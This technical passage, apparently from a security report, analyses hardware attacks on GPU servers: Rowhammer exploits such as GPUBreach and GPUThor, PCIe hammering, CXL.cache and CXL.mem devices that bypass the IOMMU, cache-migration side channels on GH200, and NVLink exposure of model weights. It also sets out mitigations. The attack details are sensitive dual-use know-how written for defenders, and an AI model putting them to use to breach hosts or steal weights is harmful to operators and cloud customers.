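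The result with both protections on therefore depends on one bit flip on one card. Other usable flips probably exist, because the paper's flip counts imply that the A6000 has 384 banks, which means the researchers had searched only about 1% of its memory. They took four days to find suitable bits and less than two minutes to carry out the final stage.

Some press reports overstate these results. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access with ECC on for all four cards on which GPUThor flipped bits, but the researchers showed it only on the A6000. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) presents two triple-bit errors as results with ECC on, but the researchers found them on an A5000 with ECC off.

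Double-bit errors can also disrupt a shared GPU without giving the attacker root access. Each error stops every program on an A6000 and requires a reset, and the researchers could cause about one an hour.

### What this means for data centre GPUs

Servers for large models mostly use GPUs with high bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6, and neither GPUBreach nor GPUThor produced bit flips in HBM. Lin, Qu and colleagues found no flips when they tried GPUThor on an A30, a server GPU with HBM2. They also found none on the L4, L40 and A10 server cards, which use GDDR6, or on the consumer RTX 4090. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA saw no flips on HBM2e cards with the same patterns.

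These negative results do not prove that the cards are safe. Lin, Qu and colleagues suggest that the other GPUs may have a different built-in defence, which a more sophisticated hammering pattern might defeat. They also cite a 2023 experimental study of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, so researchers do not regard this type of memory as exempt. In its July 2025 Rowhammer notice, NVIDIA indicates that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Cards in those generations with ECC inside the memory chips turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

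The Next Web also repeats a report that the attack could still give root access on the A100, a widely used server GPU. Lin, Qu and colleagues argue more narrowly that the A100 can confine a detected error to the program that caused it but should miscorrect a triple-bit error too, because it uses the same class of ECC. They do not report causing one on an A100.

GPUBreach's attack on the driver does not depend on the type of memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues repeated it on an L4 and a laptop RTX 3080 by simulating the bit flips, since they could not produce real ones on either card. It worked with driver versions ranging from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The simulation shows what an attacker could do after gaining control of such a GPU's memory, but not that Rowhammer can provide that control. An attacker who gained that control another way, such as through altered GPU firmware, might be able to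 use the same driver flaws on a server with HBM.

The researchers list two configurations as untested: Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a GPU into isolated partitions, and confidential computing. Both support unified virtual memory, which moves data between GPU and host automatically and is required for GPUBreach. The paper's summary table reverses the entries for unified virtual memory, but the text is clear that the attack fails without it.

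### NVIDIA's response

The Toronto team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its July 2025 notice, which recommended ECC. Google paid a bounty of $600. The team reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August.

OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for research, summarized NVIDIA's new notice for its members. NVIDIA now recommends enabling ECC and IOMMU isolation together, and choosing data centre products where security matters most. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and to review how users share GPUs. The notice has no CVE number, and a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

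According to OSG, NVIDIA also advises that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the GPU to the host. The IOMMU blocks GDDRHammer, GeForge and the version of GPUThor that uses double-bit errors, but it did not block GPUBreach, or GPUThor after the triple-bit error. "Substantially limit" is therefore fair, but an operator should not rely on the IOMMU to block the route completely.

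NVIDIA could block the route GPUBreach uses by adding the missing checks to its driver. TechRadar reported that no patch was available, and OSG doesn't mention one. Lin, Qu and colleagues successfully reused GPUBreach's exploit for GPUThor, which suggests that the flaw was still present in the driver they tested. Operators should ask NVIDIA which release, if any, checks everything the driver reads from the GPU. GPUBreach's code is public, and the GPUThor team plans to release its code on 15 November 2026.

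### Where the chain can break

Lin, Yan and colleagues propose that the driver treat all data from the GPU as untrusted. It would copy each message into memory that the GPU cannot reach, then check every value before using it. Without the copy, the GPU could change a value after the check, which is the kind of error DMARacer finds in Linux drivers. This would restore the IOMMU's protection of the host, but it would not stop one program from reading another's weights in GPU memory.

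To prevent that theft, the driver could keep page tables permanently apart from programs' data, so that no program controls the rows next to them. GPUBreach also suggests limiting the use of small pages, which would require an attacker to fill far more memory but could make access to data shared between GPU and host up to 256 times slower.

| Measure | Who can apply it | What it stops | What remains possible |
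|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Operator | Attacks that use single flips | Root through rare triple-bit errors, or through double-bit errors if the IOMMU is off |
| IOMMU in lazy or strict mode | Operator | Direct access to unmapped host memory | Theft from GPU memory; attacks on the driver |
| A separate GPU for each customer | Operator | Theft from other customers' GPU memory | Root access for an untrusted program on the host |
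| Checks on data from the GPU | NVIDIA | The known route to root with the IOMMU on | Theft from GPU memory |
| Page tables apart from program data | NVIDIA | Control of the page tables by this method | Damage to weights and other data |
| Stronger defences in the memory | GPU and memory manufacturers | Most or all bit flips | Attacks on GPUs already in use |

The stronger defences include counting the activations of every row and refreshing its neighbours before their bits flip. Manufacturers could also use ECC that corrects several wrong bits, or add a cryptographic code to each page table so that the GPU can detect a changed entry.

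Operators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected memory errors, which GPUThor produces in large numbers. But Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Unlike a detected double-bit error, a silent triple-bit error also doesn't cause the GPU to retire the damaged row.

### Hammering host memory from a PCIe device

A device can also use Rowhammer directly on the host's memory. In *Thunderhammer*, Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) used a PCIe card to repeatedly access the same rows of host DRAM until bits in neighbouring rows flipped. Such a card can corrupt memory it has no permission to access while accessing only memory it is allowed to use.

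The researchers used a commercial FPGA card designed for PCILeech. On two older computers with DDR3 memory, one request about every 117 nanoseconds was enough to flip bits. Their DDR4 machine had a defence similar to the one in GDDR6, and they had to access at least eight rows in turn to defeat it. The card's USB connection made it too slow for this, so they reconfigured it to repeat a stored sequence, which allowed a request about every 17 nanoseconds. They report bit flips in DDR4 through both a PCIe slot and a Thunderbolt port.

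An IOMMU should not be able to stop such an attack, because it checks whether a device may access a page but not how often. Dumitru and colleagues claim only that the attack could bypass the IOMMU "in principle". They ran their first tests with virtualization off, so the card could use physical addresses and choose any row. Those tests do not show that the attack works with address translation on.

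Translation would make the attack harder, because the attacker could not tell from IOVAs which physical rows the card's pages occupy. The card would need enough pages in the same bank, next to a row that contains something worth changing. A network card with large receive buffers may have such pages, especially if the driver uses 2 MiB mappings. Dumitru and colleagues note that Throwhammer, an earlier attack through RDMA network cards, could bypass IOMMU isolation, so the idea has some experimental support.

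The kernel could protect its own data by keeping DMA buffers in a physically separate part of DRAM. GuardION, an earlier defence against DMA-based Rowhammer on Arm, isolates memory this way. ECC in server memory also makes such attacks harder, but Dumitru and colleagues cite a study in which Rowhammer worked reliably despite ECC.

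## Cache-coherent links between CPU, GPU and memory (NVLink-C2C and CXL)

A GPU on an ordinary PCIe link copies data from host memory, and the copy is out of date as soon as the CPU changes the original. On a cache-coherent link, the hardware keeps the copies consistent. The GPU can then cache host memory as a CPU core does, and can use a program's page tables instead of separate DMA mappings. NVIDIA's Grace processors connect to their GPUs through such a link, NVLink-C2C. Compute Express Link (CXL) is an open standard that provides similar coherence over PCIe's wiring. On both links, the IOMMU checks a device when it requests a physical address, but a malicious device may be able to access memory without making that request.

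### How a device joins the CPU's caches

CPUs cache memory in blocks called lines, usually of 64 bytes. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger, 2023) describes how a CXL device labels each line it holds as modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. To change a line, the device requests exclusive ownership from the host. The host makes all other caches give up their copies, and the device then changes its own. If a CPU core later reads that address, the host sends the device a message called a snoop, and the device returns the new data.

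A coherent device's write can stay in the device for some time before it reaches DRAM. While the device owns a cache line, the CPU gets the line's contents from the device.

### A GPU load on Grace Hopper

Grace Hopper (GH200) combines a 72-core Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. According to *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024), it has a system-wide page table in CPU memory and a second table that only the GPU uses. Suppose a program allocates ordinary memory, and a thread on the GPU reads from it:

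1. The GPU looks up the virtual address. If its own table covers the address, the GPU translates it without involving the CPU.
2. Otherwise, the GPU sends an ATS translation request over NVLink-C2C to the SMMU, Arm's version of the IOMMU.
3. The SMMU walks the system-wide page table and returns the physical address and permissions, which the GPU caches.
4. The GPU requests the data at that physical address, and the CPU side supplies the latest copy from a CPU cache or from DRAM.
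5. The data travels back over NVLink-C2C into the GPU's caches.

NVLink-C2C carries up to 450 GB/s in each direction, according to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026). That is about seven times as fast as a PCIe Gen5 x16 link, and 140 GB of model weights would cross it in about 0.3 seconds.

According to *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024), the GPU uses ATS for pinned buffers and for all memory that a program allocates in the ordinary way. For "managed" memory, which CUDA moves between the CPU and GPU, the GPU uses ATS while the data is in CPU memory and its own page table while the data is in GPU memory.

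Sharing a page table exposes more of a program's memory to the GPU. On Grace Hopper, the GPU can use the SMMU to translate any address in the process, not only those in buffers that its driver has mapped. In a program that serves a model, pages that the programmer never meant the GPU to use may hold passwords or encryption keys. Strict mode doesn't help, because the driver has no separate mapping for each buffer that it could remove.

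The CPU can also read GPU memory directly. Linux treats it as another block of system memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (2024). An attacker with full control of the host's kernel could therefore read weights in GPU memory with ordinary load instructions. Ordinary program data can also end up in GPU memory, where the SMMU does not check the GPU's access.

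### What a compromised GPU could reach

The SMMU checks permissions in step 3, and the request in step 4 contains only the resulting physical address. This is the ATS weakness described earlier, but it is harder to avoid here. Some NVIDIA GPUs need ATS even when the IOMMU is otherwise bypassed for them, as Chen explains in *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices*, a set of Linux patches from May 2026. Gunthorpe says these GPUs appear to the system as PCIe devices but use different electrical links and send cache requests like CXL's. Grace does not support ATS for PCIe cards, but the GPU sends its requests over NVLink-C2C instead.

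Turning ATS off for the whole machine, the earlier remedy, would therefore break the GPU's access to host memory. Chen's list of affected devices also includes ConnectX-10, a family of network cards connected by NVLink-C2C. Such a card would have this kind of memory access and also be exposed to traffic from outside the server.

The table below is an inference from these designs. It does not report attacks on a Grace machine.

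| What the attacker controls | Bare metal | GPU assigned to a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary GPU program | Memory of its own process | Memory of its own process in the guest |
| The GPU's page tables, as in GPUBreach | GPU memory, and host pages that the SMMU will translate for the GPU | GPU memory, and guest pages that the SMMU will translate for the GPU |
| Firmware that can send any physical address | Possibly all CPU memory | Possibly all CPU memory, including the hypervisor and other guests |

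In a virtual machine, the SMMU can apply a second translation table, controlled by the hypervisor, before it returns an address. This confines the GPU to memory the hypervisor allows, as long as the GPU uses only the addresses it receives. The RISC-V option of returning guest addresses to a device would not suit a coherent GPU, because the CPU and GPU must identify a cache line by the same physical address.

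The last row depends on whether GPU firmware can choose the physical address in a request, and whether anything on the CPU's side of the link checks it again. An operator should ask NVIDIA about both. The same questions apply to Grace Blackwell, which also uses NVLink-C2C. The ACS settings described earlier cover only the separate PCIe route between the GPU and its network card.

### Leaks between partitions of one GPU

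In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) demonstrated an attack on GH200 machines from two cloud services. The attack reveals what another customer is doing but does not read memory. The researchers divided the GPU into Multi-Instance GPU partitions and put the attacker and victim in separate containers that shared one host driver.

The leak comes from automatic page migration. The GPU counts its accesses to CPU memory, and by default the driver moves a 64 KB page into GPU memory after 256 accesses. All partitions share one pool of counters, and about 360 to 380 pages can exhaust it. One customer can therefore push out the counter for another's page and prevent its migration, and the other customer can detect that the page has not moved. Work by one customer also delayed the driver's response to another's migrations.

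Two cooperating programs could send 8,500 bits per second this way with a 1.5% error rate, or 15,500 with an error rate of about 5%. Sending a 32-byte key would take 30 milliseconds at the lower speed, but sending 140 GB of weights would take more than two years even at the higher one. An attacker could also time the driver to recognize which language model a neighbour was running, with roughly 90% accuracy, and to estimate the length of the model's input to within 4.6 tokens on average.

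NVIDIA replied that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack does not require a shared link. Their experiment supports this, since what the partitions shared was the counters and the driver. A provider that gives each customer a whole GH200 avoids this sharing.

### The three CXL protocols

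CXL devices fit into PCIe slots and combine up to three protocols on one link. The protocols differ in which party can access memory and where that access is checked.

| Protocol | Who accesses whose memory | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| CXL.io | The device reads and writes host memory by ordinary DMA | In the IOMMU, at each request, unless the device uses ATS |
| CXL.cache | The device reads, changes and caches host memory | In the IOMMU, when the device asks for an address; a firmware setting can also block access |
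| CXL.mem | The CPU reads and writes the device's memory | In the CPU's page tables; the device then decides which memory cell the address refers to |

Every CXL device uses CXL.io. A network card might add CXL.cache, a memory expansion card adds CXL.mem, and a GPU with its own memory could use all three.

CXL.cache uses only physical addresses, partly because the host can reliably track which caches hold a line only if every cache uses the same address for it. Speed is another reason. Das Sharma and colleagues list access rights checks among the delays on the PCIe path that CXL.cache and CXL.mem avoid. According to Linux Plumbers Conference slides from 2022, each message covers one line of data, so it has room for little more than a command and a physical address. It cannot identify which virtual function of a shared card sent it.

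A compliant device gets the address through ATS. The IOMMU's reply also indicates whether the device may cache that address or must use CXL.io. Chen quotes the CXL 4.0 specification as requiring this reply before a device can use CXL.cache, and concludes that the device cannot reach host memory without ATS. This holds for a device that follows the specification, but a student at the University of Lübeck tested a device that violated it.

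### An FPGA that read host memory in strict mode

For the bachelor's thesis *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.cache protocol*, Dörfling (2025) used an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA card in a server with a Xeon Silver 4514Y processor. The card sent CXL.cache requests with freely chosen physical addresses, none of which it had obtained from the IOMMU. It could read arbitrary host memory even though the IOMMU was on and in strict mode.

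The attack needed the server's firmware to trust CXL devices. The CXL specification defines three levels of trust:

- Trusted devices can reach all memory.
- Partly trusted devices can reach only memory attached to CXL devices.
- Untrusted devices cannot use CXL.cache at all.

Dörfling confirmed that the lower levels blocked access to host memory. But the setting applies to every CXL device in the machine, so an operator who trusts one accelerator also trusts all the others. Dörfling suggests, but does not test, that a malicious memory expansion card could exploit this by sending CXL.cache requests too, since the two protocols share parts of the link.

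The result is credible because it agrees with the protocol's design. A control test showing that the IOMMU blocked ordinary DMA from the same card would strengthen the evidence. Dörfling confirmed that the card belonged to an IOMMU group, but it would also belong to a group if the IOMMU were in passthrough mode, without restricting its DMA.

Dörfling found no commercial devices with CXL.cache in December 2025 apart from FPGA accelerators. The risk shown in the experiment therefore applies more to future GPUs and network cards than to current GPU servers.

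In a short test with Intel TDX, which protects confidential virtual machines, Dörfling read the first line of every page that could belong to one, once through the card and once through the host's kernel. The values always matched, so the card gained no more access than the kernel already had. The test did not identify which pages were actually private and did not include writes.

### Leaks through the cache protocol

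A CXL.cache device could reveal what the CPU is doing even if new hardware restricted it to approved addresses. Dörfling's card could time its reads to determine whether a line was in a core's own cache, in the cache shared by all cores, or only in DRAM. It could also write directly into the shared cache. *Cohet* (2025) presents such writes as a fast way for an accelerator to return results.

Intel normally lets a device's ordinary DMA fill only two of the places in each section of the shared cache. Dörfling's card appeared to fill all 15, which would let it evict other programs' data and observe when they fetched it again. In the thesis, Dörfling did not check whether the limit worked on that machine, so this finding is less certain.

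Dörfling also proposes an untested method in which a device takes ownership of a cache line and waits. When the CPU next uses the line, the type of snoop shows whether the CPU is reading or writing. An attacker who can already read all of memory has little use for this, but it could matter on lines that two customers share.

### How Linux might contain a caching device

Linux developers disagreed in January 2026 about whether CXL.cache makes the situation worse. Gunthorpe argued that a PCIe device can already reach the whole system if the IOMMU accepts its translated requests, so CXL adds nothing. Dan Williams, another kernel developer, replied that access to the CPU's caches gives an attacker new side channels. Gunthorpe is right about how much memory is exposed today. Williams's point would matter more if hardware started checking physical addresses, because the side channels would remain.

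They agreed on a safer way to start such devices. The IOMMU would block all DMA from power-up, including translated requests. Software would then verify the device before the kernel loaded its driver, gave it access to memory and turned on ATS. Existing IOMMU drivers would need changes, because Intel's turns on ATS as soon as the kernel finds a device, while Arm's waits until the kernel assigns the device a translation domain. Gunthorpe wants Intel's driver to do the same as Arm's. The procedure would keep out a device that fails verification, but it would not restrict one that an attacker compromises later. Dörfling's result also does not show whether a block in the IOMMU stops CXL.cache requests.

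Protecting the host is even harder when a virtual machine controls the device. In the slides *CXL Cache (safe) support*, AMD engineer Lucero (2025) considers ATS insufficient in this case because the host cannot trust the device. Checking every request in the IOMMU would be safe but would lose the speed that CXL.cache is meant to provide. Lucero suggests not allowing CXL.cache for guests or ordinary programs for now. Lucero also asks whether a device that cached more lines than it had declared might crowd out other devices.

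Developers have proposed patches to give virtual machines accelerators with CXL memory. The host keeps control of the settings that place the device's memory in its address space. In a June 2026 review in *vfio/pci*, Cheng reported a problem that might let a guest hang the host by accessing that memory, though the test machine's firmware could have been the cause.

A lasting solution probably needs new hardware. Dörfling proposes that the CPU store a list of permitted address ranges for each CXL port. The IOMMU could instead attach a cryptographic code to each address it gives out, and the root port could reject requests without a valid code. The second approach resembles DMAAUTH, but the code would have to fit into CXL's very small messages.

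### A memory card that merges two addresses

With CXL.mem, the CPU reads and writes memory on a card, the reverse of DMA. The card can therefore read or change weights stored there without DMA, and neither the IOMMU nor the CPU's page tables can stop it.

*Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.mem protocol* (Boje, 2025), another Lübeck thesis, tested whether the host would detect a memory card that mishandles addresses. Boje built a 16 GiB card from an FPGA and made it ignore the highest address bit, so each address in the upper 8 GiB mapped to the same memory cell as an address in the lower 8 GiB. After Boje cleared the CPU's caches, data written to one half always appeared in the other, and the host reported no fault.

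The experiment shows that the host relies on the card to decode addresses correctly, but it does not show a practical attack on another customer. When Linux used the card as normal memory, the server froze once it needed more than about 8 GiB, so Boje had to keep the card out of the general memory pool, which required administrator access to the host.

### Memory shared between servers

CXL 2.0 lets up to 16 servers use memory from a common pool through a switch, and CXL 3.0 extends pooling to hundreds of servers and lets them share the same data. An ACM Queue article explains that each server maps the memory it can use into its own physical address space. A server's page tables control what its own programs can reach but have no effect on other servers.

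According to the 2022 slides, CXL has no central access control, so every memory device has to check requests itself. Separation between servers therefore depends on the pool's devices and the management software that configures them. A mistake in one device's table could let a server read another server's model.

A permission table with two bits per 4 KiB page, for each of 128 programs on each of 256 servers, would need 2 TiB to cover 1 TiB of memory. Permissions for larger ranges are more practical but less precise. A pool can also move memory from one server to another without a restart, so the operator has to make sure the old contents are erased first.

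### What CXL's security features cover

CXL's link encryption, IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), protects data from someone who taps the connection or controls a switch along the way. The device at the end decrypts the data, so IDE would not have stopped either Lübeck experiment. According to the 2022 slides, IDE depends on trusting the endpoints.

Device authentication, for instance with SPDM, can also detect altered firmware if the device measures its firmware correctly, but it cannot detect unknown flaws in genuine firmware.

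CXL 3.1 added TSP, a security protocol that lets confidential virtual machines use CXL memory. It covers the identity and configuration of memory devices and the encryption of their stored data. An operator who runs models directly on an ordinary host would get little from TSP, because it is meant to protect confidential virtual machines.

### NVLink between GPUs

A GPU's page table can also map memory on other GPUs. Requests to that memory travel over NVLink and bypass the root complex, so the host's IOMMU and ACS settings do not affect them.

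NVIDIA's GPU driver controls which of these entries a program gets. In larger systems, the links run through NVSwitch chips, and NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software sets the routes between GPUs. For example, a cloud provider can use it to divide eight GPUs into two groups of four, so the switches carry no traffic between the groups. The provider has to run Fabric Manager outside the customers' virtual machines, since anyone who controls it could change the groups.

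These partitions separate groups of GPUs, but GPUs within a group can still reach each other. A large model usually occupies a whole group. In a group of eight, an attacker who controls one GPU's page tables, as in GPUBreach, might therefore be able to read all of the model's weights instead of only the eighth stored on that GPU. This is an inference from how GPUs address each other's memory, and it depends on whether the receiving GPU also checks the access. More weights could be exposed in NVIDIA's rack-scale Grace Blackwell systems, where NVLink connects 72 GPUs. An operator who runs several models in such a rack can limit the exposure by giving each model its own partition.
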